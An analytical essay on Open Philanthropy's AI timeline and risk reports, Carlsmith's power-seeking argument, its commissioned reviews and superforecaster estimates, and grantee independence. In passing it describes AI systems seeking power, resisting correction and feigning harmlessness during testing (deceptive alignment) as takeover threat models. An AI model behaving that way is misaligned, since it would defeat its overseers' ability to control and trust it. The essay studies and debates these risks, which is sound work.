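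Yudkowsky's most concrete argument is about algorithms. If the computation needed for a task only halves every two or three years as methods improve, then programs using the methods of 2006 should have been able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times as much computing power as AlphaGo used. He thinks they plainly could not have. In 2006, researchers had barely begun to train networks with many layers, and they had no standard way to turn much more computation into better results.

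The OpenPhil character in the dialogue also makes a good reply to Yudkowsky, asking how the estimate can be uninformative if he is confident that it is too late. Yudkowsky grants "some justice to that" and revises his position. He now says that the biological estimate provides very little information about the date, and that he thinks Cotra's dates are too late because of his own, separate view of AI. He declines to give a median of his own.

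Near the end he mentions meeting an effective altruist who was puzzled, even offended, that he hadn't moved his estimate towards Open Philanthropy's. This is a clear example of deference, though he doesn't blame the funder for it and says that Open Philanthropy mostly kept to the substance when it discussed timelines.

### A latest plausible date or a best guess

Karnofsky had already given his answer in a recent post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out to him but still found the method useful. He argued that by the time somebody can afford to build transformative AI by brute force, somebody will probably have built it that way or found a cheaper way. The forecast therefore gives a rough latest date, and new methods would only make transformative AI arrive sooner. Cotra makes this argument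 in the report, so Yudkowsky was wrong to suggest that she assumes today's methods will be the ones that work.

In his December 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky also defended Moravec. He argued that most people in 1988 thought strong AI was so distant that it could be ignored, and that if it arrives between 2025 and 2060, Moravec's guess of 2010 or 2020 will look much better than theirs. He doubted that past forecasts fit Platt's law very closely. He noted that his own median was 40 years away, and that several people he knew had read Cotra's analysis and arrived at 15 or less. He conceded that people who expect AI soon on other grounds have no reason to change their minds because of the report.

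Yudkowsky's comparison with watts isn't quite fair. By 2020 researchers had measured how language models improved with more computation, and nobody had found anything similar for power consumption itself. The link between computation and ability therefore came from experiments on AI. The forecast used biology to guess how much computation would be enough, and Yudkowsky is right that this guess was very weak.

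The bound also depends on brute force working at all. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off at roughly what GPT-4 might be able to do. Karnofsky thought something not far from the GPT design was a strong contender. So far Karnofsky has been closer. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective finds that AI's progress since 2020 has come from more computation, and that no new paradigm has upset the calculation.

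Yudkowsky was closer on the speed of algorithmic progress. His Go example, which he meant to discredit the method, works better as a correction to one input. A reader who accepted it could have kept Cotra's model, raised the rate of algorithmic progress, and got an earlier date. Kokotajlo's use of the spreadsheet shows that people could learn from the model while rejecting many of its numbers, which is hard to explain if it contained no information.

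But Karnofsky was defending a weaker claim than Cotra's. He treated the forecast as a latest plausible date, which leaves open how much sooner AI might come, while she had offered 2050 as a rough central estimate. His own series used her probabilities as she had, in a table of forecasts by year. A grantee who used the report as Karnofsky recommended would have said that transformative AI would probably come by the 2050s and might come much sooner. A grantee who planned for 2050 as the expected date also needed to believe that the reasons for delay would roughly cancel out the cheaper routes, and had only Cotra's judgment to support that belief.

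## The power-seeking AI report and the reviews its sponsor commissioned

Cotra tried to estimate when transformative AI might arrive, and her colleague Joe Carlsmith examined whether it would be dangerous. His *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) splits the case for worry into six premises, gives each a probability and multiplies them. Open Philanthropy then asked outsiders to estimate the same probabilities. Some of them worked for organisations it funded, so their answers are some of the best evidence of what grantees told the funder when it asked for criticism.

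### The six premises

Carlsmith starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal. An AI will usually achieve more if it has more money and computers and nobody can switch it off. A capable AI whose aims are slightly wrong may therefore have a reason to gain power over people and to resist correction. A nuclear leak is hard to clean up, but it doesn't involve this kind of resistance.

He is concerned with AI systems that have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". In the table, each probability assumes that all the premises above it are true.

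| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those in use seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
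| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith bases his first estimate, 65 per cent, partly on "recent investigations at Open Philanthropy" and offers little else to support it. Someone who treats Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports as two separate reasons for concern is therefore counting some of the same research twice.

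Carlsmith found the third premise much harder to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build an AI that would never seek power in any situation. But developers may only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually meets, and he thought training strongly against visible power-seeking might help a lot. However, an AI might pretend to be harmless during testing, or a company might use a system it had doubts about because its competitors were using theirs.

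He also expected smaller failures to serve as warnings, and he thought the world might well respond to them before one caused a trillion dollars of damage, or about six Hurricane Katrinas' worth. He thought it more likely than not that people would keep control even after a failure of that size.

Carlsmith did not think the total was very reliable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, it ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He would have added a percentage point or two for disasters that don't fit the premises. In May 2022 he added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent, but he gave no new probabilities for the individual premises. Readers therefore cannot tell which premises he had come to think more likely.

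He also wrote that the people he talked to most about AI risk were "*heavily* selected for being concerned", and that he was too, since he had chosen to work on existential risk at Open Philanthropy. He tried to adjust his numbers for this but admitted that it was hard.

Other writers soon borrowed Carlsmith's structure. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) includes a table matching its own claims to his premises. The blogger who wrote *Summary: Existential risk from power-seeking AI* had received grants from Open Philanthropy, including for the blog, and disclosed them.

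### Twelve published reviews

In a form called *Alignment report reviewer questions*, Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers to summarise the argument, say whether they found it clear and convincing, comment on the definitions and give their own probabilities. They returned the form to Open Philanthropy, which passed their answers to Carlsmith by default, though they could also send Open Philanthropy private comments.

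Carlsmith published the twelve reviews whose writers agreed to publication, along with his replies. Two are anonymous, and he added the last in July 2023. An academic economist who works on AI also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format, so outsiders can't tell whether it would change the conclusions they draw from the other twelve.

| Reviewer | Chance of catastrophe by 2070 | A main reason or concern |
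|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 0.00002% | Wanted a better argument that AI would seek power |
| Anonymous computer scientist | under 0.001% | Had doubts about the definition of APS systems |
| Ben Garfinkel | 0.4% | It may be easy to select for AI that doesn't seek power |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 0.5% | Rivals and other AI systems would keep a rogue AI in check |
| David Wallace | 2% | Building such AI may require understanding its goals |
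| Anonymous software engineer | 2% | Early warnings would prevent large failures |
| Christian Tarsney | 3.5% | Large failures are somewhat easier to avoid |
| Neel Nanda | 9% | Carlsmith neglected biases in decisions to use AI |
| Ben Levinstein | 12% | Carlsmith neglected the balance between safe and unsafe AI |
| Eli Lifland | 30% | Safe AI is harder to build than Carlsmith thinks |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 65% | AI will come by about 2030 and the response will be poor |
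| Nate Soares | over 77% | AI will come soon and society will mishandle it |

The median estimate is 2.75 per cent, halfway between Tarsney's estimate and the one shared by Wallace and the software engineer. Seven reviewers gave estimates below Carlsmith's original 5 per cent, and five gave estimates above it.

The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest, but the disagreement is less strange than that ratio suggests. Thorstad's total is so small mainly because he gave 0.1 per cent to the premise about the difficulty of building safe AI and 0.5 per cent to humanity losing power. If he had used Carlsmith's 40 per cent for both and kept his other numbers, his total would have been about 0.7 per cent. The anonymous computer scientist may have misunderstood the last premise. Without these two reviewers, the estimates still range from a minor concern, at 0.4 per cent, to an emergency,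 at over 77 per cent.

At least four of the twelve worked for organisations the funder supported. Soares ran MIRI, and Garfinkel worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Thorstad and Tarsney were philosophers at the Global Priorities Institute, also at Oxford. Both the lowest and the highest estimates in the table came from these four.

These reviews are good evidence against the simplest version of the pressure theory, in which people at grantee organisations repeat the funder's number. Soares and Thorstad both disagreed strongly with Carlsmith and let Open Philanthropy publish their disagreement. Of the four, only Tarsney came close to Carlsmith's figure.

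But it's easier to disagree with a funder that has just asked for criticism than to send it an unwelcome memo. The grants had gone to the reviewers' employers, and a philosopher's career depends more on other philosophers than on Open Philanthropy. MIRI's pessimism was already public, so Soares had little to lose by repeating it. The reviews therefore can't show how the head of a small organisation would describe the risk in a grant application, or what junior staff say when their director agrees with the funder.

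In his acknowledgements, Carlsmith thanks two of the reviewers, Garfinkel and Soares, for comments on earlier stages of the work.

### What the reviewers accepted and rejected

Garfinkel's answers to *Alignment report reviewer questions* suggest that Carlsmith's report partly persuaded him. He found it balanced and much clearer than almost anything else on the subject. Its discussion of why people might use AI systems they know to be misaligned changed his views the most. He was least convinced by the claim that AI systems with a wide range of goals would tend to seek power.

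Garfinkel's counterexample was a couch potato. Someone who spends most of the day playing video games can still make plans and understand what power is, but doesn't try to take over anything. This doesn't seem to depend on a delicate balance of goals that a small change would upset. Garfinkel thought that talk of an AI's "objectives" makes harmless behaviour sound as precarious as the stillness of an object with thousands of rockets strapped to it, which stays still only if they all cancel out.

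Carlsmith replied that even a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and might do other things if power became easy enough to get. He thought the real problem was building a couch potato that could also outdo people at science, strategy and hacking. But he conceded that many excellent scientists are a bit like couch potatoes, and that he could easily imagine improving their science without making them much hungrier for power. Thorstad had similar doubts about power-seeking, which he later developed in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*.

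Aschenbrenner (2021), filling in the same form, said that Carlsmith's report had helped him clarify his thoughts but that he found it too pessimistic about keeping AI in check. He argued that China is already a powerful agent with bad aims, the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the second-largest military, and that other countries hold it in check. He expected the same to happen with AI. If a system started wreaking havoc, he said, the US Navy could stop its shipments of computer chips.

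Carlsmith answered that AI systems could hold one another in check and still leave people with no power. Humans compete with each other, and no single human has taken over the world, but this hasn't given chimpanzees any power. I think this is a good reply to the comparison with China, because the countries that check China are run by people. But it doesn't show that people will lose the competition, and Aschenbrenner expected them to have plenty of help from narrower AI systems.

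In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares said he thought Carlsmith was far too optimistic. He called Covid-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that governments would still not ban the riskiest research on viruses. He saw no reason to expect governments that can't stop a handful of academics to stop an industry that is making huge amounts of money. He also doubted that there would be a trillion-dollar warning from AI, since a system able to do that much damage would probably be close to being able to kill everyone.

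Carlsmith found the comparison with virus research "fairly compelling" but noted that much smaller disasters at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island had turned people against nuclear power. He told Soares he was thinking of revising his estimate of how likely it was that a trillion-dollar failure would end in humanity losing power. This may partly explain why his overall estimate later rose, but he does not say so in his note.

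These reviewers all accepted only part of Carlsmith's argument. It is harder to tell how much the argument changed their minds, because an estimate written after reading a report doesn't show what the reader thought before. Garfinkel's remark about the section that changed his mind is better evidence of the report's influence on him than his estimate of 0.4 per cent.

Rohin Shah was not one of the twelve, but he tried the exercise for the Alignment Newsletter. He assigned a probability to each of Carlsmith's six premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3 per cent, then decided that he had set one premise too low and that 4 per cent was more accurate.

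### The superforecasters

Most of the twelve reviewers already worked on AI or philosophy. To get a different sort of reader, Open Philanthropy paid $231,000 to Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters. Twenty-one superforecasters reviewed the report, ten with expertise in AI and eleven without. They gave their first answers alone in September 2022. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where the reviewers could challenge one another and other superforecasters joined in. It collected final forecasts in May 2023.

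| | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters alone, 2022 (median) | Superforecasters together, 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
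| Stated overall probability | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the six premises | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

By 2023 the superforecasters thought the first three premises were more likely than Carlsmith had. They thought people would probably be able to build APS systems and want to, and that safe ones would probably be much harder to make. But they were much more confident than Carlsmith that people would cope with the results, so his arguments about timing and technical difficulty don't seem to be what made them skeptical.

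Their median overall estimate of 1 per cent is about five times the product of their median estimates for the premises. This is partly because each median comes from a separate question. The person in the middle on one question is often far from the middle on the next, so the medians need not multiply to the overall median. In 2022 the stated median was lower than the product, at 0.3 per cent compared with 0.9 per cent.

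Some forecasters also gave totals much higher than their own premises implied. One of the AI experts put the overall risk at 15 per cent, though the probabilities they gave for the premises multiply to about 0.4 per cent. That forecaster may have had in mind disasters that don't fit Carlsmith's steps, or may not have trusted the multiplication, a worry covered by an extra question in the survey. Another answered "20% or around 0%". Such answers make it risky to read much into the difference between 0.2 and 1 per cent, but nearly all the estimates were well below the 10 per cent that Carlsmith had reached by then.

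The superforecasters also gave a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2070, half their figure for APS systems. They evidently thought an AI could meet Carlsmith's definition long before it counted as AGI. If AGI arrived by 2070, they saw a 6 per cent chance that losing control of it would wipe out humanity or drastically curtail its future by 2200. That is higher than their 1 per cent estimate partly because it assumes AGI arrives and allows another 130 years.

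Carlsmith moved only "somewhat" towards the superforecasters' views. Their written arguments did little to change his mind, and he was unsure how much weight to give their forecasts alone, because superforecasters have proved themselves mainly on shorter-term questions. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people consider AI less dangerous than he does. He compared himself to the experts in another forecasting tournament who still disagreed with superforecasters about extinction after debating them.

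His first two reasons are fair. In 2021, replying to comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he had listed things that would raise his estimate, including a higher forecast from people with a record of predicting such catastrophes decades in advance. Superforecasters have no such record, so he was applying the same standard when their forecast was lower than his. The third reason is harder to judge, because anyone can say they had already taken the critics into account, and he never said how much disagreement he had allowed for.

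### Whether the steps push the total down

Soares also objected to Carlsmith's method, which he suspected of the "multiple-stage fallacy". This is Yudkowsky's term for listing many stages that an event has to go through, giving each a moderate probability and getting an overall probability that is much too low. The standard example, described in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. A 50 per cent chance at each of the remaining two would have given him a 25 per cent chance of winning the nomination, while prediction markets gave him 75 per cent.

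The multiplication is correct as long as each probability assumes that the earlier stages have happened, but people find this hard to do properly. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* by Kaufman quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that Silver was probably picturing the weak candidate he saw in 2015, when he should have pictured the much stronger one who would already have won the first four stages.

Soares applied this to Carlsmith's report, arguing that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will say something like 50 per cent for each premise. Six such premises give about 1.5 per cent, and three give 12.5 per cent. Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent falls between the two. Carlsmith had anticipated the problem and included a version with only three premises, which also comes to about 5 per cent. But he had tried to make the two versions agree, so their agreement wasn't much of a test.

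Soares then tested the effect on himself. He got 77 per cent with three premises and about 69 with six, and took this as a sign that the longer version had lowered his numbers. The effect is real, but small compared with the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's. Kokotajlo's six premises multiply to about 44 per cent, but he gave 65 overall. If the six steps decided the answer, the reviewers would have ended up near 1.5 per cent, and several were far from that. The format could still matter more for readers with no firm view, who are most likely to write down something close to 50 per cent for each premise.

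Carlsmith replied that some arguments really do need many things to be true. For example, it is unlikely that you will be hit by lightning while a shark is eating you, just after you have won the lottery, because all three things must happen. He said that any hidden factor linking the steps should become its own premise. In Silver's case, that might have been "Trump is a very effective campaigner". For AI, he thought the candidates included a very fast jump in capabilities and general societal incompetence. He also doubted that disasters outside his premises made up more than half of the risk.

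Soares wanted Carlsmith to try listing the things that must all go right for humanity to survive. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. Soares gave these probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, purely as an illustration, which makes the chance of survival 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith found this helpful but pointed out that people might survive with only two of the three, so the answer depends on whether all three are necessary.

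Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made a related complaint in his review. He compared AI to a strategy board game, in which players think about how to reach a winning position. Carlsmith had asked how a disaster might happen, which encourages readers to imagine one dangerous AI and ask whether people would stop it. Lifland thought they should ask how the world reaches a point where nobody anywhere will release such an AI. When many companies and governments could release one, a very high probability of failure may be right, but people hesitate to write it down because it feels overconfident. His own estimates for the premises gave a probability of 30 per cent, and he put the probability of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40 per cent.

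Carlsmith accepted that the world needs to reach such a point and that he could have emphasised it more. But he thought forecasting a good future in general would bring in too many other issues, such as a pandemic or people misusing safe AI. Lifland answered that one could ask which situations are stable enough to prevent a catastrophe without asking which are ideal. I think Lifland is right about that, and his question would have been a useful seventh one for the reviewers.

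*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes an error in the opposite direction, in which listing many separate routes to an event can make it look too likely. Suppose there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a 2 per cent chance. The chance that at least one leads to disaster is about 18 per cent. Someone who overestimates each chance at 10 per cent will get about 65 per cent.

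A forecaster who commented on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* defended breaking questions into steps, saying that people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events and that the steps usually correct for this. Kaufman, who had used the method to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing bodies for later revival) would work, also defended it. He wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would make him sign up, so he had no motive to add steps until the number came out low.

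In a comment on the same post, Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote that 5 per cent means being 95 per cent confident that no such disaster will happen, which seemed to him far too sure. He suspected that effective altruists often give modest figures in public because higher ones sound alarmist. Carlsmith said he was trying to avoid exaggerating in either direction. But if Bensinger is right, the pressure came from wanting to look sensible to outsiders, and it would have affected the funder's own staff as much as its grantees.

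### Critics the sponsor chose

A sponsor that picks its own reviewers can leave out the critics it fears most. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who has called this kind of worry speculative science fiction, is not among the named reviewers. All twelve also answered Carlsmith's questions, using his definitions, and his replies appear beside their comments. If they had all agreed with him, that would have been very weak evidence that he was right.

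It matters more that the reviewers disagreed with the report and that Open Philanthropy made this public. The superforecasters are the best example. Open Philanthropy spent $231,000 on their forecast, which came out at a fifth of the original figure from its own researcher, Carlsmith. He announced the result himself and listed the differences premise by premise. A funder that only wanted to reassure its grantees would have had good reason not to publish the result.

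Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate falls between Thorstad's and Soares's, so a suspicious reader could again say that the funder wanted extreme forecasts to make its own look moderate. The evidence of good faith would be stronger if the funder had committed, before the forecasts came in, to what it would change in response to a low one. Without such a commitment, readers can't tell whether a funder that pays for criticism, publishes it and carries on as before has ignored the criticism or has read it carefully and found it unconvincing.

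The reviews are probably most useful to people who read them alongside the report. A grantee who had seen only Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent, or his later 10, had little basis for judging it except trust in him. With the reviews, they could find the premise on which they agreed with Garfinkel or Soares and change the probability Carlsmith had given it.

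## Whether grantees publish findings that contradict their funder

Open Philanthropy asked Soares and Thorstad to comment on Carlsmith's report, and both disagreed with it. Publishing a contradiction unprompted and then applying for another grant takes more courage. If grantees were under strong financial pressure, few would do this, and those who did would tend to lose funding afterwards.

Four cases allow a partial test. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that AI would take decades to automate all remote work. Marius Hobbhahn, who helped found Epoch, argued in late 2022 that the date in Cotra's biological anchors forecast was too late. David Thorstad criticized the theory behind Carlsmith's report in a paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. MIRI has long thought catastrophe far more likely than Carlsmith does.

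| Who disagreed | Claim | Funder's staff at the time | Funder's money before | Funder's money after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, April 2025 | AI does all remote work in about 20 years (median) | Cotra's 2022 median for transformative AI was 2040 | $13.3 million to Epoch since 2022 | $8.5 million the same month, then $26.1 million in 2026 |
| Hobbhahn, late 2022 | Enough computation for transformative AI by 2036 (median) | 2052 in Cotra's original model | $2 million to Epoch | $3.7 million to his new organisation, Apollo Research |
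| Thorstad, November 2024 | Theorems about power-seeking don't show that AI would disempower humanity | Carlsmith's risk estimate was above 10% | Grants to the institute | He had already moved to Vanderbilt University |
| MIRI, since before 2015 | Catastrophe is very likely | Karnofsky thought it unlikely but important in 2016 | None when it formed this view | $3.75 million in 2017 |

### Epoch AI and the founders of Mechanize

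Epoch worked closely with Open Philanthropy from the start. *Announcing Epoch* describes their collaboration and names Tom Davidson, who wrote the funder's takeoff report, as an adviser. *Our funding* lists $47.8 million from the funder between June 2022 and October 2026. That is over 95 per cent of the donations for which Epoch gives an amount, so few organisations would have more reason to avoid annoying the funder. Epoch leaves out gifts below $70,000, and it also does paid work for companies such as OpenAI.

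In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) estimated that people around the world earn about $20 trillion a year for work they could do remotely. If the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years. Erdil expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies after 2000, so he put his median at about 20 years and gave a 30 per cent chance to ten.

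Erdil also calculated that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains. He assumed 10^15 FLOP per second for each brain, the figure Carlsmith had reached for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Erdil therefore shared at least one assumption with the people he disagreed with.

Erdil's median works out to 2045. Cotra had moved hers to 2040 in 2022, as Astral Codex Ten notes, so the two dates were only five years apart, although they measure slightly different things. Erdil's date was also earlier than the 2050 in Cotra's original report. In 2025 his date seemed late because most people in AI, including many of his colleagues at Epoch, had come to expect automation much sooner.

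Erdil disagreed more seriously about how AI would change the economy. Karnofsky's series relies heavily on AI automating science. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Matthew Barnett rejected the idea that AI would automate science first and everything else later. They estimated that spending on research and development had produced only about a fifth of the growth in American labour productivity since 1988. They also judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do required abstract reasoning alone. An AI that could do the other eight, which include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials, could probably do most ordinary jobs as well.

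They still thought that broad automation might make the economy grow ten times faster, which Davidson had found plausible in his 2021 report for the funder. So they accepted one of the funder's conclusions but rejected a common argument for it. This suggests that they had weighed the arguments, since people trying to please the funder would have had little reason to dispute the mechanism.

The $8.5 million grant came in the same month as Erdil's essay, but Open Philanthropy had probably decided on it earlier, so it is weak evidence of how the funder reacted. The 2026 grants are better evidence. They include $2.7 million for tracking data centres and $22.7 million in October, by far the largest grant Epoch has received from any funder on its list.

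But by then Erdil, Barnett and Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu had left. In April 2025 they launched Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do people's jobs. Its declared aim is to automate the whole economy. Fortune reported that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu "a traitor". On the Effective Altruism Forum, one person asked whether Epoch should return unspent donations if its views had changed since it raised the money. Another concluded that organisations should hire people who share their values.

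This anger came from other people in the field and was mostly about the company. Hardly anyone minded that Erdil's timeline was too long. The episode still shows that a researcher could have reasons to keep quiet that are unrelated to the next grant.

Jaime Sevilla, who was running Epoch, said in the forum discussion that he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more. He had also written that, on balance, he supported faster AI development. These statements went much further than a disagreement over dates, and the funder could easily have found them before it approved the 2026 grants. However, Sevilla pointed out that people who disagree with him still rely on Epoch's data, so the funder may have been paying for the data despite his opinions.

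The Mechanize founders became much blunter after they left. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) compared Yudkowsky and Soares's case to theology. They argued that engineers make technologies safe by releasing them, finding faults and fixing them, and that this has already worked for language models. They also rejected the comparison between AI training and evolution. Evolution can only change an animal's genes, while training adjusts every connection in the network directly, so they thought developers had much more control over the result.

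Erdil and Barnett's two Epoch essays are about economics and forecasting, and don't challenge the case for catastrophe in this way. Epoch's funding may have made them cautious, but there are other possible explanations. Epoch avoids advocating positions on AI policy, and by November 2025 the three had a company to defend against people who said it would destroy the world. Some forum users also remembered them being openly sceptical of the usual AI safety arguments well before they left Epoch. Their case is at most weak evidence that the grants kept them quiet.

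### An earlier date and a new organisation

Hobbhahn kept the structure of Cotra's model and changed the numbers he thought were wrong. He assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 1.3 to 1.6 years, rather than Cotra's 2 to 3.5. He also thought a transformative model would need less computation than a human brain, while Cotra's best guess was ten times more than a brain. He cut the weight on the evolution anchor from 10 per cent to 3 per cent, and on the genome anchor from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. His median estimate was 2036, 16 years earlier than hers.

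One of his corrections, slower progress in hardware, made the date later. He said he had collected his disagreements before he knew how they would change the date overall, and would have argued for a later date if they had supported one.

His personal median at the time was 2041, though, because he also allowed for wars, pandemics and other things that the model left out. That was almost the same as the 2040 median Cotra had reached a few months earlier, so she had already moved most of the way towards his view when he contradicted her published report. In December 2023 he added a note saying that he now expected AGI by 2030 or earlier, which put him further from Cotra's last published date.

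In July 2022 a different fund had given Hobbhahn a $30,103 stipend for independent research, according to the grant record *Marius Hobbhahn*. He then founded Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models are deceptive. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records $1,535,480 in June 2023, about seven months after he criticised the forecast. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research — General Support* records another $2,178,700 in May 2024, five months after he moved his median to 2030.

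Disagreeing with Cotra did not stop Hobbhahn from getting funding. But his disagreement strengthened the case for a grant to Apollo, because testing AI for deception is more urgent if AI is coming sooner than the funder thinks. A finding that this work could wait until 2080 would have been a harder test of the funder's tolerance for disagreement.

### Disagreement about the danger

Thorstad's disagreement is harder for the funder to accept because it weakens the case for spending on AI safety at all. Carlsmith argues that power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that something can be useful to you without your pursuing it by any means necessary. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Supporting the fear of catastrophe requires showing that AI systems would want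 power so much that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

Thorstad then looks at mathematical results that are supposed to help with this. In one, by Soares and a co-author, a superintelligent agent divides its resources among regions of the universe. It drains any region it doesn't care about, and drains others if it can do more with their resources elsewhere. Thorstad complains that such models often describe an agent intelligent enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why it shouldn't. They also provide little evidence about what engineers would do, because showing that a carelessly chosen reward could produce a dangerous agent doesn't show that careful people would choose such a reward.

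This is a direct attack on two of Carlsmith's six premises, and a grantee published it under its own name. However, we can't learn much from grant records about what consequences Thorstad faced. By the time the paper came out, he was at Vanderbilt University and no longer employed by the institute. Academic philosophers also build careers by disagreeing with people, so his example is weak evidence of what a policy researcher on a one-year grant would dare to write.

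MIRI disagreed with its funder in the opposite direction, being more pessimistic, and still got its 2017 grant. One of Daniel Dewey's reasons for not giving it more was that few AI researchers valued its work, which is a different objection from saying it was too pessimistic. But the two are hard to separate in practice, because an organisation that thinks ordinary research will fail is likely to do unusual research, and experts who don't share its pessimism may see little point in it.

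### The 2023 contest

In March 2023, Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 for essays that might influence its views on either how likely it is that somebody will develop AGI by 2043 or how likely an existential catastrophe from loss of control would be if AGI arrived by 2070. It received 135 entries and gave prizes to six.

| Winning essay | Prize | Direction suggested by the title |
|---|---|---|
| *AGI and the EMH*, by Halperin, Mazlish and Chow | $50,000 | Later: markets don't expect AGI within 30 years |
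| *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, by Pope | $50,000 | Less danger |
| *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, by Wheaton | $37,500 | Less danger |
| *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, by Freitas-Groff | $37,500 | Unclear |
| *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, by Cohen | $25,000 | Less danger |
| *"Dissolving" AI Risk*, by Bates | $25,000 | Probably less danger |

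(The "sharp left turn" is the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to new areas while its good behaviour does not. "Deceptive alignment" means that an AI behaves well in training in order to hide other aims.)

Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy also awarded the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament on existential risk. It called the results, which also pointed towards less danger, the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament, but in December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, it recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later research.

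Yudkowsky later complained that Open Philanthropy had "predictably" given all the money to people arguing for longer timelines and lower risk. He compared them to dissidents whose only criticism of Stalin is that the country needs two Stalins. He thought the funder's real mistake was being too calm about AI, so it could look open-minded by rewarding people who were even calmer.

The titles mostly support his claim about the direction. None of the six suggests an argument for earlier AI or greater danger. It is harder to tell whether the judges were biased, because the announcement doesn't include how many of the 135 entries argued each way. If 80 per cent of the good entries took the calmer side, six winners picked at random would all be on that side about a quarter of the time. If the good entries were evenly split, the chance would be less than 2 per cent.

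There is a decent reason to expect most entries to argue that Open Philanthropy was too worried about AI. In early 2023, it already took AI much more seriously than most economists and forecasters did, so most people who disagreed with it held that view. But many people in Yudkowsky's circle could have written a good essay arguing that it wasn't worried enough. Some may have thought it pointless to enter, as he would have.

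His comparison with Stalin works less well. Open Philanthropy was spending large sums because it thought AI might be catastrophic, so someone who persuaded it that AI was even more dangerous would have given it a reason to spend more. Wheaton's title, if correct, would remove one of the main reasons for much of the research it was funding. The sceptics' arguments were therefore a bigger threat to its AI programme, though Yudkowsky is right that a foundation may find sceptics more respectable company than people who say everyone will die.

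The prizes also fit what the judges said they wanted. They warned that they had sometimes rewarded an essay they disagreed with because it made its argument clearly, and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other winners. They also asked researchers not to treat the winning topics as the ones the funder most wanted to see, so they knew people would look for hints.

An extreme conclusion did not guarantee a prize. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 below 1 per cent, and their entry did not win. The announcement includes the judges' reasons for liking the winning entries, but no information on whether any of them changed Open Philanthropy's estimates or grants.

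### Disagreeing about where the money should go

A funder can accept a grantee's AGI timeline more easily than a claim that it is wasting its money. If a grantee concludes that AGI will arrive in 2030 rather than 2040, the funder can keep most of its grants and speed some of them up. But suppose a grantee concludes that safety tests mostly give AI companies an excuse to release dangerous models. A funder that accepts this has to reconsider its grants to everyone who runs such tests, and those people will also read the report.

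By 2026 Coefficient Giving had organised its staff so that it did not have to settle on a date for transformative AI. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes one team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams plan for a range of timelines. Grantees with median forecasts of 2029 and 2045 could both fit in. A grantee that thought AI posed no catastrophic risk would have more trouble, whatever its timeline.

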